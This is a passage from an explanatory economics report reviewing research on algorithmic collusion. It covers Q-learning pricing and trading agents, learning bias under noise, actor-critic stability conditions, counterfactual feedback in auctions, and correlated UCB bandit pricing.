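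Collusion also persisted with more firms, at 72.7% for three and 66.6% for four. A longer memory, which would let agents count the periods of a price war, did not increase it. Agents that remembered two prices did about as well as before (75.7%), and agents that remembered three did worse (64.5%). The researchers suspect the cause is the size of the table, which grows from 555 entries to about 760,000 with three remembered prices. Each entry needs many visits before its value is reliable.

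### Traders who hide behind noise

Calvano and colleagues cited financial markets as an example of a setting where agents can see prices but not each other's actions. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) put Q-learners into a simulated market of this kind in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*.

In each period, two speculators learn the true value of an asset in advance and submit orders. Noise traders submit random orders, which have the same effect as the demand shocks. A market maker sees only the total of all orders and sets the price. If the asset is worth more than usual, both speculators buy, but buying more raises the price and reduces their profit on each unit. Their joint profit is greatest when each submits an order three-quarters of the competitive size, the same ratio as 75 to 100 in the two-firm market.

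The market also contains investors who buy more when the price falls and ignore news about the asset's value. When there are many of them, the market maker sets prices mainly to avoid building up an inventory, and the speculators' orders show clearly in the price. When there are few, the market maker tries to set the price equal to the asset's likely value. The speculators then have to trade cautiously to avoid revealing what they know, and noise dominates the price. The researchers proved that trigger strategies cannot sustain collusion in a market with few of these investors, whatever the level of noise trading, or in any of their markets if noise trading is heavy enough.

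In their simulations, an agent's state variable consists of last period's price and asset value and the current asset value. The first two let the agent respond to a price that moved further than the news justified. With many price-sensitive investors and little noise trading, the agents reached a profit gain of about 75%, with profits about 10% above the competitive level.

To find out what kept profits high, Dou and colleagues injected an unexpected noise order in a single period. Speculators did not react to an order about 0.25% the size of their average order. After orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, they traded more aggressively in the next period, by roughly the same amount each time, and responded more weakly in the period after that. This looks more like Green and Porter's trigger than the sloping rule that Calvano and colleagues found. The researchers then removed last period's price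 from the state variable, and the profit gain fell to zero. This is the best evidence in either study that punishment was producing the profits, because the change took away the means of punishing and left the rest of the market the same.

As the researchers increased noise trading, the profit gain first fell, as the theory of imperfect monitoring predicts, and then rose again. In very noisy markets, the agents earned well above the competitive profit without having learned to punish. When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively for a period, it profited at the other's expense, and the other did not respond. A higher discount factor also had little effect on profits in these markets, although it raised them in the market with little noise. If the threat of future punishment had sustained the profits in the noisy markets, a higher discount factor would have raised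 them there too. In markets with few price-sensitive investors, the agents also earned high profits without punishment at low noise levels.

### How bad luck eliminates aggressive trading

The profits in the noisy markets come from a bias in the learning process, which the two-firm market can illustrate. Suppose the rival produces 100, and demand is usually 300 but occasionally rises to 400 or falls to 200. For simplicity, suppose also that the agent chooses between two outputs, counts only current profit and uses a learning rate of 0.15. In a normal period, an output of 100 earns 10,000 and an output of 87.5 earns 9,844. Both entries in the table start correct, so the agent produces 100.

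A temporary jump in demand does no lasting harm. If demand rises to 400, the agent earns 20,000, and its entry for 100 rises to 11,500. The agent keeps producing 100, and each normal period removes 15% of the remaining error. After 20 normal periods, the entry has fallen to about 10,060.

If demand instead collapses to 200, the price falls to zero and the entry for 100 drops to 8,500. The agent then switches to 87.5, so it stops collecting the experience that would correct the mistake. One exploratory try at 100 in a normal period raises the entry only to 8,725. It would take 14 such tries to bring it back above 9,844, and exploration may have almost stopped by then.

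Large outputs are more vulnerable to this than small ones, because a fall in demand reduces profit in proportion to output. If demand collapses again while the agent is producing 87.5, the entry for that output falls to 8,531, which is still above 8,500, so the agent keeps producing 87.5. An agent that had first abandoned 87.5, and then faced a collapse while producing 100, would have switched back to 87.5.

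Since a collapse in demand hits both firms at once, both may cut their output to 87.5 in the same period. Each then earns 10,938, a profit gain of 75%, and the entry for 87.5 in its table rises towards that figure. Either firm could now earn 11,250 by returning to 100, but its entry for 100 is still 8,500, so both can keep their output low without having learned to punish.

Dou and colleagues use a much lower learning rate, 0.01, so in their market it takes worse luck, or a longer run of it, to make an agent give up on an action. But agents still keep testing actions they overrate and stop testing ones they underrate. Profits from aggressive orders vary most with the noise, so agents tend to discard those orders. In an earlier version of the study, Dou and colleagues report that profits in noisy markets rise with the learning rate, as they should if this bias is the cause, because a higher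 rate gives each piece of bad luck more weight.

Dou and colleagues call both outcomes collusion. They attribute the first to "artificial intelligence" and the second to "artificial stupidity", and they accept that the second may not count as collusion under Calvano and colleagues' definition. In this report's terms, the second is a seemingly collusive outcome. Dou and colleagues also warn that limiting an algorithm's memory or complexity might prevent price-trigger punishment but worsen the learning bias.

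Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the word "collusion" because colluding means having a secret agreement, and the researchers say their agents have none. This is fair as a point about ordinary usage, but the agents in the low-noise market do fit the economists' definition of tacit collusion. The objection is stronger for the noisy market, where one agent can exploit the other without being punished.

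### Has the learning simply not finished?

The learning bias raises a doubt about the whole line of research, because if algorithms can earn high profits by failing to learn something, their apparent punishments may also be a sign of unfinished learning. A related worry is that the learning takes too long for the result to matter in practice.

A firm with a discount factor of 0.95 gives less than 1% of its total weight to everything after the first 100 periods, yet the agents of Calvano and colleagues need hundreds of thousands of periods to converge. Those of Dou and colleagues need between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which at one period per second would take between eight months and almost 1,600 years.

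Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, saw no immediate reason for alarm in such results. The later journal version concludes that Q-learning finds collusive equilibria only on timescales that are irrelevant to the firm's own objective. It also notes that the simulated competitors all use the same algorithm, settings and set of possible prices, start at the same moment, and keep the algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperforms it. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise their software this closely, and existing law already covers such agreements.

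Calvano and colleagues partly answer the question of timing. Their agents start to restrict output long before their strategies stop changing, and firms often train software in a simulated market before using it in a real one. Dou and colleagues say that hedge funds also train trading algorithms on simulated markets.

Training in advance helps only if what an agent learns with one partner carries over to another. Calvano and colleagues took agents that had finished learning, gave them new partners and switched exploration off. The profit gain fell at once from about 75% to about 40%. Much of the coordination was therefore specific to the original pair. The gain climbed back above 60% within a few thousand periods and approached its new long-run level in 5–10% of the original learning time. This recovery weakens the objection that competitors would have to start at the same moment. The rest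 of the synchronisation problem remains, because both partners still used the same algorithm and had trained in the same market.

Dou and colleagues give two reasons why real trading algorithms might be alike. First, firms may build on similar underlying models or buy from the same supplier, which is plausible. Second, they argue that no speculator would want a better algorithm, since rivals would upgrade in turn and everyone's profits would disappear. This second argument assumes that firms hold back from adopting better software, which is itself a form of collusion that would need explaining. If a better algorithm brings even a temporary profit, each firm has a reason to adopt it first. *Artificial Collusion* finds that a simple alternative beats Q-learning, so the claim that firms would keep using these agents has a serious problem.

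The doubt about unfinished learning concerns exploration. Earlier simulations had produced high profits without any punishment, and Dou and colleagues list several of them, including Abada and Lambin's 2023 study of learning algorithms that manage electricity storage. *On Mechanism Underlying Algorithmic Collusion* (Xu and Zhao, 2024) supports the doubt with a theorem about Q-learners that have no memory of past prices. The theorem covers a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition between two identical firms. If exploration stops completely, such agents can stay at any matching pair of prices forever. Xu and Zhao proved that if the agents instead always keep exploring a little, they spend almost all of their time at the competitive outcome as the exploration rate approaches zero.

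The proof shows that a single experiment by one agent is enough to start a move from any other resting point to a new one, and that a chain of such moves leads down to the competitive price. No single experiment can move the agents away from the competitive price once they reach it. Game theorists call such an outcome stochastically stable. So in this class of games, high prices among learners without memory are a sign that exploration ended too soon.

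The theorem describes the eventual outcome, which can take a very long time to reach. In Xu and Zhao's simulations with a small, constant exploration rate, the agents reached the competitive outcome when the discount factor was below about 0.75. Above that, high prices could persist for the length of the run. Xu and Zhao attribute this to the discounted future value in the Q-learning update. When the discount factor is high, this term inflates the early estimates for low prices, so the return from a successful price cut later falls short of them and the agents abandon it.

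Calvano and colleagues responded to an earlier version of the criticism, by Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* (2021). They argued that those critics had studied algorithms that explore mechanically, and reaffirmed that algorithms that explore at random learn genuinely collusive strategies. The same researchers took a more qualified position in *Algorithmic collusion* (2023). They accepted that learning algorithms sometimes arrive at high prices even where collusion is impossible by design, and examined which rates and types of exploration lead to this "spurious" result and which lead to real punishment.

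Xu and Zhao's theorem assumes that agents have no memory, so it does not settle what happens when they remember last period's price. Agents without memory cannot punish, so this assumption excludes the strategies that Calvano and colleagues say their agents learned. Some proofs, such as Possnig's, show that learners with memory can settle on a collusive equilibrium, but they cover much simpler games than these markets.

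Two experimental results also suggest that unfinished learning does not fully explain the high profits. In the price-only market, Calvano and colleagues found that more exploration tended to raise the profit gain. If the agents had merely failed to find a profitable deviation, more exploration should have lowered it. In the low-noise trading market, the profit gain disappeared when the agents could no longer observe the past price, which would not have happened if high profits came only from a failure to learn. On this evidence, agents do learn to punish in markets with little noise, but it is much less certain that firms would ever run these particular algorithms for long enough for that to happen.

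### Changing costs, volatile demand and neural networks

Other researchers have looked at different sources of noise. In Klein's *Autonomous algorithmic collusion* (2021), Q-learners took turns setting prices and reached collusive equilibria when they had few prices to choose from. With more prices, they increasingly ended up in cycles that kept prices above the competitive level. Ballestero's *Collusion and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) added production costs that fluctuate over time, and the agents' prices still settled above the competitive level.

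All of these agents store their estimates in a table. Newer systems use neural networks, which can handle far more information. Sravon, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *How Market Volatility Shapes Algorithmic Collusion*, compared a Q-learner with two such systems, Double DQN and DDPG, and with particle swarm optimisation, which searches for the best current price and has no memory. Double DQN replaces the table with a network that estimates the value of each price. DDPG uses one network to choose a price from a continuous range and another to evaluate it. The researchers tested each algorithm against a copy of itself in three standard models of demand, with and without persistent demand shocks that the agents could not observe.

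Without shocks, the neural-network systems colluded about as much as the Q-learner or somewhat more. In the logit model, in which buyers choose at random but favour the better offer, the profit gain was 36% for Q-learning, 42% for Double DQN and 46% for DDPG. With large, persistent shocks, the results for Q-learning went in three directions:

| Demand model | Profit gain without shocks | Profit gain with large, persistent shocks |
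|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0.36 | −2.99 |
| Hotelling (buyers spread along a line between two sellers) | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Linear | 0.04 | 1.31 |

In both markets, the shocks changed what the profit gain measures more than they changed how the agents priced, so the profit gain alone does not show that noise destroys collusion in the logit market and creates it in the linear one. In the logit market, the Q-learners charged 1.63 without shocks and 1.66 with them. Their profit gain collapsed because the shocks raised the competitive price from 1.47 to 1.91 and the agents hardly raised theirs. In the linear market, profits rose above the monopoly benchmark while prices hardly moved. Even particle swarm optimisation, which priced close to the competitive level, recorded a profit gain of 1.11 there.

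The design also limits what the study can show about punishment. The agents see each other's prices, so the shocks add noise to payoffs without hiding a deviation. The runs last only 10,000 periods, which gives the Q-learner an average of about three visits to each of its 3,375 Q-table entries. At its stated rate of exploration, it still acts at random more than a fifth of the time when the run ends. The results are therefore better evidence about pricing early in learning than about the strategies agents eventually reach.

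In a presentation for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, Goldstein (2026) described follow-up simulations in which the speculators' algorithms can plan ahead rather than only react to the last price. These algorithms learned to trade aggressively together, which pushed prices into a bubble, and then to unwind their positions together, which caused a crash. In the earlier simulations, colluding algorithms traded less than competing ones would, so a regulator who looked only for unusually restrained trading would miss this newer kind of collusion.

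## Which information enters the learning rule

Dou and colleagues ended collusion among the traders in their low-noise market by removing last period's price from the state variable. Every designer of a learning agent decides what the agent sees before it acts (the state variable) and what it uses afterwards to revise its estimates (the update). A rival's past price in the state variable gives the agent something to punish or reward, while using that price in the update can show the agent what a different action would have earned.

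### Which equilibria can learners reach?

In *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion*, Possnig (2024) derived mathematically where two actor-critic learners can settle, given the state variable they share. The critic estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, as a Q-table does. The actor is the agent's current policy, which sets one output level for each state. After every period, the actor moves a small step towards the output with the highest estimated value, with some random exploration added, and the steps shrink over time. Firms can choose any output within a range.

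If the critic's estimates become accurate, the output it rates highest is the firm's best reply to its rival's current policy. In the long run, the learners then follow a differential equation,

$$\dot{\rho} = B(\rho) - \rho,$$

where ρ contains both firms' policies and B(ρ) their best replies. The policies come to rest only at an equilibrium, where each is a best reply to the other, but exploration keeps pushing them slightly off that point. At a stable equilibrium, the best replies lead back to it after any small disturbance. At an unstable one, some small disturbances grow. Possnig proved that learners settle at a stable equilibrium with positive probability and at an unstable one with probability zero. They may also end up in a permanent cycle.

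Without a state variable, learners in the two-firm market converge to the competitive output of 100 each. If one firm drifts to 101, the other's best reply is 99.5, so the disturbance halves at each step and dies out.

Now give both firms a state with two values, A and B. Producing 100 in both states is still an equilibrium, because a firm whose rival ignores the state has no reason to pay attention to it. Possnig showed that this equilibrium is stable when

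$$\left|\, b + \delta\,\frac{P'_{AB}+P'_{BA}}{1-\delta+\delta\,(P_{AB}+P_{BA})}\cdot\frac{u_2}{u_{11}} \,\right| < 1,$$

and unstable when the left-hand side is greater than 1. Here *b* is the slope of the one-period best reply, which is −0.5 in the example. $P_{AB}$ is the probability of moving from state A to state B, and $P'_{AB}$ is how much one extra unit of output raises it. The last fraction compares the harm a firm suffers from an extra unit of its rival's output ($u_2$ = −100) with how quickly its own marginal profit falls as it produces more ($u_{11}$ = −2), so it equals 50. The first term is the firm's incentive within the period, and the second is its incentive to steer the state. Competitive play becomes unstable when the incentive to steer is strong enough.

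### The same price data, used in two ways

Suppose the state records only whether last period's price was above or below a cutoff. An extra unit of output makes a low price more likely by the same amount in both states. It therefore raises the chance of moving from "high" to "low" by as much as it reduces the chance of moving from "low" to "high". The two effects cancel, leaving only *b*, so competitive play is stable and the firms can learn it.

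Possnig's alternative is a "direction-switching" state. A low price switches the state between A and B, and a high price leaves it unchanged. Extra output now makes both switches more likely, so the effects add up. In one version of the example, demand follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 29, the discount factor is 0.95 and the cutoff is 62.5. When both firms produce 100, the price falls below the cutoff in one period out of ten, and one extra unit of output raises that chance by 0.6 percentage points. The second term is about 2.37 and the whole expression is 1.87, so competitive play is unstable.

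To see why, suppose one firm's output drifts to 99 in state A and 101 in state B. Its rival then prefers to be in A, so it cuts output in A to keep the price up and stay there, and raises output in B because only a low price will get it out. The rival's best reply is about 98.1 in A and 101.9 in B, which nearly doubles the gap, and the first firm's best reply widens it further. If the state instead records only the last price, and one firm's output drifts to 99 after a high price and 101 after a low one, the rival's best reply is about 99.9 after a high price and 98.9 after a low one. The gap has halved and changed direction, and it soon disappears.

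Under the direction-switching state, the learners may move towards an equilibrium with low output in A and high, punishing output in B. This has the same form as the best cartel scheme of Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, in which very low prices during a price war help to end it. Possnig showed that such equilibria exist and can be stable for a class of markets. When firms choose from a fine grid of outputs, the best of these equilibria comes arbitrarily close to the best symmetric collusion available.

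In a numerical example, Possnig ran 960 simulations for each state variable, each lasting a million periods. With the last price as the state, every run ended close to competitive play. None did with the direction-switching state, and 99.8% ended near the most profitable collusive equilibrium. That share was still 98.1% when the runs started within 1% of the competitive outputs.

These simulations gave each agent the exact long-run value of every action, so they confirm the mathematics but don't show that a real critic could learn those values in a useful amount of time. Possnig also chose the cutoffs that support the best collusion, and both firms observe the same state. Two firms that designed their software separately would have to choose the same rule and cutoffs, and keep agreeing on which state they were in. This coordination problem made Green and Porter doubt tacit price-war schemes,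 and it would be much easier to solve if both firms bought their software from one supplier.

Enough noise in the market price can keep competitive play stable even when the state is well chosen. In the two-firm example, if the standard deviation of demand rises from 29 to about 47, competitive play becomes stable again for any choice of cutoffs, because one firm's output then has too little influence on the state.

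Calvano and colleagues' Q-learners had only last period's price as their state and still reached a profit gain of 76%. This is consistent with Possnig's result, because a stable equilibrium is one that learners can reach, and other equilibria may be stable too. For the class of markets where the direction-switching state supports collusion, Possnig proved that competitive play is the only symmetric equilibrium when the state is last period's price. However, that proof covers a state with only two values. The Q-learners' state had 37 values, which let them punish a slightly low price mildly and a very low one harshly.

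*Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) applies the same approach to firms that set prices. It derives the conditions under which learners reach the competitive equilibrium and uses them to assess two policies: limits on the data that algorithms may take in, and competition among software providers. The formula above gives one reason to expect price competition to be more fragile than quantity competition. A firm usually raises its price when a rival does, so *b* is positive. If *b* is 0.5, a steering term of 0.5 in the same direction is enough to destabilise competition, compared with 1.5 for the quantity-setting firms in the example.

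A regulation that only limited which data an algorithm receives could easily miss the difference between the two state variables. Both have two values and use only the market price and a cutoff. The only difference is that the next direction-switching state also depends on the current one. A regulator would therefore need to know what the software stores as well as what data it receives. In an earlier version of the work, Possnig suggested that a regulator who knew the firms' profits, market demand and the state variable could calculate whether the algorithms could learn a given equilibrium.

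### Learners with a finite memory

A state variable can also be a record of the last few periods. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) gives a result close to a folk theorem for learners with such a memory under perfect monitoring. If Q-learners are patient enough and their memory is long enough, they can settle on almost any feasible combination of profits that gives each player more than the lowest profit its rivals can force on it. In the two-firm market with outputs of 75 and 100, a firm can always secure 10,000 by producing 100. The result therefore covers equal profits from just above the competitive level up to 11,250 each, along with many unequal divisions.

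The theorem assumes that the agents' Q-tables start close to those of the target equilibrium and that the learning rate is small. The agents then keep to the equilibrium forever, with a probability that can be made as high as desired. So collusion can survive continued learning once the agents are close to the equilibrium, but the theorem does not establish how often agents that start from scratch would get close to it. Training in advance would not necessarily provide the right start, since Calvano and colleagues' trained agents lost nearly half of their profit gain when paired with new partners.

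The convergence results also cover imperfect monitoring, including private signals that differ between players. When the signal is public, learners can reach the type of equilibrium that includes Green and Porter's price wars. The strategies that learners can acquire under private signals are a different set from the equilibria that economists usually study, so one set can't simply be substituted for the other.

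Possnig finds state variables under which competition is never learned, while Askenazi-Golan and colleagues find that nearly everything can be. Much of the difference comes from the actions available. Possnig's firms can adjust their output by any amount, and each tiny change by one firm alters the other's best reply, which is how a disturbance grows. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues give players a finite list of actions and consider equilibria in which every deviation is strictly worse, so a small error in a player's estimates leaves its best action unchanged. When outputs in the two-firm market come in steps, deviating from competitive play is also strictly worse, so learners that start near it can stay there.

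Learners can settle in many different equilibria. *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (2026) uses stochastic stability to determine which ones they will end up in. Xu and Zhao used the same concept to show that learners without memory end up competing. By contrast, when policies can respond to past play, every stochastically stable outcome gives even the worst-off firm almost its full collusive profit, provided that the firms are patient enough, errors are rare enough, and the learning parameters are suitably chosen.

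### A bias towards cooperation

An agent can also cooperate without a state variable. *Q-learning with biased policy rules* (Compte, 2023) studies Q-learners that keep one value for each action, never stop exploring, and get information about the other player only through their own payoffs.

Such learners can fall into what Compte calls a Q-trap. Suppose both firms in the example produce 100, and each chooses between 75 and 100 at random in 5% of periods. About once in 20 periods, exactly one firm tries 75. That firm earns 9,375 instead of 10,000, so 75 looks worse than 100. Both firms try 75 together only about once in 1,600 periods, so they rarely see that it can earn them 11,250 each.

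Payoff noise affects how easily the firms escape these traps. A shock that hits both firms can lower their estimates of the payoff from 100 at the same time, and they may then switch to 75 together. When each firm has its own private shocks, they tend to switch at different times, so each sees cooperation fail. Compte found that both kinds of shock make cooperation less durable and that private shocks make the traps especially hard to leave.

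Compte then let each player add a fixed bonus, or bias, to the estimated value of cooperating. If a firm estimates the value of producing 75 at 10,000 and of producing 100 at 10,100, a bonus of 200 for producing 75 leads it to choose 75. A very large bonus would backfire, because a rival with an ordinary Q-learner would eventually discover that it can defect without consequences. But a moderate bonus can benefit the player that adopts it by making the traps rarer and shorter. Compte looked for pairs of biases where neither player gains by changing its own, and found some that sustain similarly high cooperation whether payoffs are certain or subject to shared or private shocks. In Calvano and colleagues' pricing market, biased learners without memory also charged prices above the competitive level most of the time.

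A firm could find such a bias by testing versions of its software against each other and keeping the more profitable one. It could do this without intending to collude, and an outsider would have trouble spotting the bias. However, Compte's players can only choose how strongly to bias a Q-learner. The biases might not survive if a rival could switch to a different kind of algorithm.

### Learning from prices nobody charged

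The Q-learners discussed so far all update asynchronously, learning only from the action they took. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2022) compares them with synchronous agents, which also learn from actions they didn't take. If a synchronous agent sees its rival's price and knows how demand works, it can calculate exactly what every other price it could have set would have earned.

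In the main simulation, two firms sell an identical product that costs 2 per unit to make. Buyers want one unit in total at any price up to 10. They buy from the cheaper firm and split the purchase if prices are equal. The agents have no state variable and care only about current profit, so they can't punish each other. When they updated their estimates of the value of every price together (synchronous updating), all 100 runs settled on a competitive price of 2.13 after about 105 periods. When they updated only the estimate for the price they had charged, the median final price was 8.34, and the lowest in any run was 5.06.

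The entries in the agents' tables start between 10 and 20, more than a firm can earn at any price, so that the agents will try every price. If the entry for 7.90 starts at 15, it falls by 10% each time the firm charges 7.90 while its rival is cheaper, because the firm sells nothing. After 16 such periods it is 2.78. If both firms then happen to charge 8, they split the market and earn 3 each. The entry for 8 settles at 3, and neither firm has a higher entry to try. Charging 7.90 would now win the whole market and earn 5.90, but the firm's low estimate dates from when its rival was cheaper, and nothing prompts the firm to try 7.90 again. With synchronous updating, a single period at 8 would raise the entry for 7.90 to 3.09, and the firm would undercut its rival in the next period.

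This also explains why the agents get stuck at high prices more often than at low ones. A shared price of 4 earns each firm only 1, so the agents can settle there only after every other entry has fallen below 1. They can stop searching much earlier at a shared price of 8.

When Asker and colleagues let the agents experiment for twice as long as the original learning had taken, prices fell only a little. Prices fell much more when the agents were given one rule from economics, that raising a price never increases sales. They still had no information about the rival's price or the demand function. With this rule, an agent that sells nothing at a price of 8 can lower the entries for all higher prices at once, because it would have sold nothing at those prices either. Adding competitors also reduced prices, and with five firms they showed little tendency to settle above the competitive level.

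How much these results matter in practice depends on how real pricing software learns. Asker and colleagues doubt that firms would use an agent that learns only from its own realised profit, since even a simple shopkeeper draws conclusions about prices not charged. Bichler and colleagues consider such limited feedback the realistic case. Calculating exactly what other prices would have earned requires a good model of demand, which many sellers lack, but the experiment with downward-sloping demand suggests that a rough estimate removes much of the error.

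### What happens when bidders see the winning bid

In an auction, the auctioneer can provide the missing feedback. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated two Q-learners bidding repeatedly for an object worth 1 to each. Bids were multiples of 0.05, and neither learner remembered past auctions. In a single auction, the equilibrium is for both to bid 0.95, whether the winner pays its own bid (a first-price auction) or the loser's bid (a second-price auction). The learners bid competitively in the second-price auctions, but their average bid fell to 0.24 in the first-price auctions.

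The researchers traced the difference to what happens after one bidder disrupts a shared low bid by experimenting with a higher one. In a first-price auction, the winner pays what it bid, so it gains by lowering its bid to just above its rival's, and the two can then return to a shared low bid. In a second-price auction, the winner's payment doesn't depend on its own bid, so it has no incentive to lower that bid again.

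They then told bidders the lowest bid that would have won, which let each learner update the values of all its bids, and the first-price auctions became highly competitive. Suppose both bidders have been bidding 0.30, which earns each an average of 0.35, until one moves to 0.40 and the other follows. Each now earns an average of 0.30. A learner that updates only the value of the bid it just made still has the old, higher estimate for 0.30, so it goes back to trying that bid. A learner that receives the lowest winning bid can calculate that 0.30 would now win nothing, so it sharply lowers its estimate for that bid. Google started giving bidders this information in 2019, when it moved its Ad Manager auctions to the first-price format.

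Stigler expected public bids to have the opposite effect and help a cartel. His sellers remember the bids and can retaliate, while Banchio and Skrzypacz's learners have no state variable to store them in and can use them only to correct their estimates. A bidder with a memory could both retaliate and correct its estimates, but Banchio and Skrzypacz left such bidders out because giving them a memory steers them towards collusion by design.

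Asker and colleagues did study the combination in their pricing market. They gave the agents last period's prices as a state variable and made them care about future profits:

| | No state variable, only current profit counts | Last period's prices as the state, future profits count |
|---|---|---|
| **Updates only the price charged** | Median price of 8.34 | High prices, often at the monopoly level |
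| **Updates every price** | Competitive price of 2.13 | Above the competitive level, but well below the asynchronous case |

Counterfactual feedback lowered prices in both columns, but it restored full competition only among agents that could not respond to each other's past prices. In the second column, where agents could respond, prices stayed above the competitive level partly because of the threat of lower future profits after a price cut. Asker and colleagues compared these agents with ones whose prices could not depend on history and found that a significant part of the remaining gap was unrelated to punishment.

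## High prices among sellers that do not see each other

A seller that cannot see its rivals' prices, or ignores them, cannot punish a price cut. Many real sellers may be in this position. Hansen, Misra and Pai (2021), in *Algorithmic Collusion: Supra-Competitive Prices via Independent Algorithms*, cite an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of best-selling products on Amazon used pricing software that took competitors' prices into account. They simulated two sellers that ignore each other and found that prices can still rise almost to the monopoly level when profits have little noise, but are lower when profits are noisier.

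### Less noise, higher prices

The sellers have no costs, and each one sells

$$d = 0.48 - 0.9\,p + 0.6\,q,$$

where *p* is its own price and *q* its rival's. The competitive price is 0.40, which earns each seller 0.144 per period. The joint monopoly price is 0.80, which earns each 0.192. Both sellers run an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) bandit over the 91 prices from 0.10 to 1.00. The bandit treats the effect of the rival's price as random noise.

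The researchers then added real noise to each profit, spread evenly between −1/*s* and 1/*s*, where *s* is the signal-to-noise ratio. At a ratio of 0.1, the noise can be as large as 10, about 70 times the competitive profit. At a ratio of 10, it is at most 0.1, which is still twice the difference between the monopoly and competitive profits. They ran 500 simulations at each level for 2 million periods and looked at the last 1,000:

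| Signal-to-noise ratio | Median price | Runs with the two prices less than a cent apart |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 3% |
| 0.2 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.64 | 25% |
| 2.5 | 0.70 | 54% |
| 5 | 0.74 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.75 | 69% |

If both sellers charge 0.75, the profit gain is 98%. But if one seller keeps charging 0.75, the other's best price is about 0.52, which earns it 0.240 instead of 0.191 at the first seller's expense. Nothing deters either seller from cutting its price this way, so the outcome is only seemingly collusive.

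The noisiest results are harder to interpret because heavy noise makes learning harder in general. When a single owner of both products used the same algorithm at a ratio of 0.1, the median price was 0.66, well below the optimal 0.80. Some of the gap between 0.47 and 0.40 may therefore also come from slow learning.

Two further experiments point to correlated prices as the cause. In one, both sellers used an epsilon-greedy bandit that picked a random price in 1% of periods, so they tested prices independently of each other. The median price was 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level. In the other, one seller used the UCB bandit and its rival copied each price immediately. Prices then matched those of the single owner at every noise level.

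The timing of the noise also matters. In an online appendix, Hansen and colleagues let the noise fade during the simulation, and a market that started at a ratio of 0.4 ended at a median price of 0.74 instead of 0.48. When the noise grew over time, no median price was above 0.53.

In Dou and colleagues' trading market, by contrast, heavy noise raised profits because Q-learners that got poor results by chance from aggressive trading then avoided it. A UCB bandit is less prone to this because it returns to prices it has rarely tried. The main effect of noise here is probably to stop the two sellers from synchronizing their experiments.

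### How a missing price distorts demand

The demand function shows why correlation matters. Suppose a seller fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales. If its rival's price has varied independently, the line has the correct slope, and sales fall by 0.9 for each unit of price. If the rival has always charged the same price as the seller, then *q* = *p* and the data follow

$$d = 0.48 - 0.9\,p + 0.6\,p = 0.48 - 0.3\,p.$$

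Sales now seem to fall by only 0.3 for each unit increase in price, because every time the seller raised its price, its rival did too, which sent some customers back. The price that maximises profit on this line is 0.48/(2 × 0.3) = 0.80, which is the monopoly price. The seller attributes to its own price an effect that comes partly from its rival's price, an error called omitted-variable bias.

In-between cases work the same way. Let *r* be the average change in the rival's price that accompanies a one-unit change in the seller's own. The apparent slope is then 0.9 − 0.6*r*. On a straight demand line, profit is highest where sales equal the slope times the price, so if both sellers have the same *r*, they stop adjusting at a shared price *p* where

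$$0.48 - 0.3\,p = (0.9 - 0.6\,r)\,p, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p = \frac{0.48}{1.2 - 0.6\,r}.$$

This gives 0.40 when *r* is 0, about 0.53 when it is 0.5, and 0.80 when it is 1. When *r* is 0, the sellers still have the wrong model of the market, but they end up at the competitive price anyway.

The sellers think their customers are less sensitive to price than they really are, so they charge more. The coefficient on a seller's own price is negative, and the bias moves it from −0.9 to −0.3, which is higher as a number but smaller in size, as the online appendix makes clear. The wording in the paper's abstract, that sellers "overestimate the own price sensitivity, resulting in higher prices", is confusing because a seller that thought its customers were more sensitive to price would charge less.

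What sellers already know about demand also affects prices. Hansen and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt of sellers that fit straight-line demand curves without modelling their rivals. If the sellers know the true slope and estimate only the intercept, prices converge to the competitive level. If they know the intercept and estimate only the slope, prices converge to the monopoly level, because the slope has to account for the rival's entire effect. If they estimate both, the result depends on their starting prices. Hansen and colleagues' own explanation depends on how noisy demand is, which they consider an advantage because an outsider can measure that noise but can't easily check what each seller knows about its demand curve.

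They call the regression explanation "almost correct" because it takes the correlation between prices as given. A UCB bandit doesn't fit a demand line, and nobody tells the two sellers to move their prices together, so the correlation has to come from the algorithms.

### Eight rounds by hand

Two UCB bandits can fall into step within two rounds. Take the two-firm example on its 0-to-1 scale, with 0.6 each for two high prices, 0.2 each for two low ones, and 1 for a firm that undercuts a rival earning 0. In round *t*, each firm chooses the price with the highest value of

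$$\text{average profit so far} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n}},$$

where *n* is the number of times it has tried that price. Every price gets one try before any price gets a second. There is no payoff noise. Suppose the firms happen to start with different prices:

| Round | Firm A | Firm B | A's profit | A's average for high | A's average for low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Low | 0 | 0 | – |
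| 2 | Low | High | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Low | Low | 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 4 | Low | Low | 0.2 | 0 | 0.47 |
| 5 | High | High | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 6 | High | High | 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| 7 | Low | Low | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 8 | High | High | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

After round 2, both firms have the same record: one try at the high price that earned 0 and one at the low price that earned 1. Since they use the same formula, they make the same choice in every round from round 3 on. In round 5, for instance, the high price scores 0 + 1.79 and the low price scores 0.47 + 1.04, so both firms switch to the high price.

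Neither firm undercuts the other again, so neither observes again that undercutting earns 1. The average earnings from the high price rise towards 0.6, while those from the low price fall towards 0.2. Hansen and colleagues proved that with two prices and no noise, two UCB bandits always choose the same price from the third round on, and the share of rounds in which they choose the low price falls towards zero.

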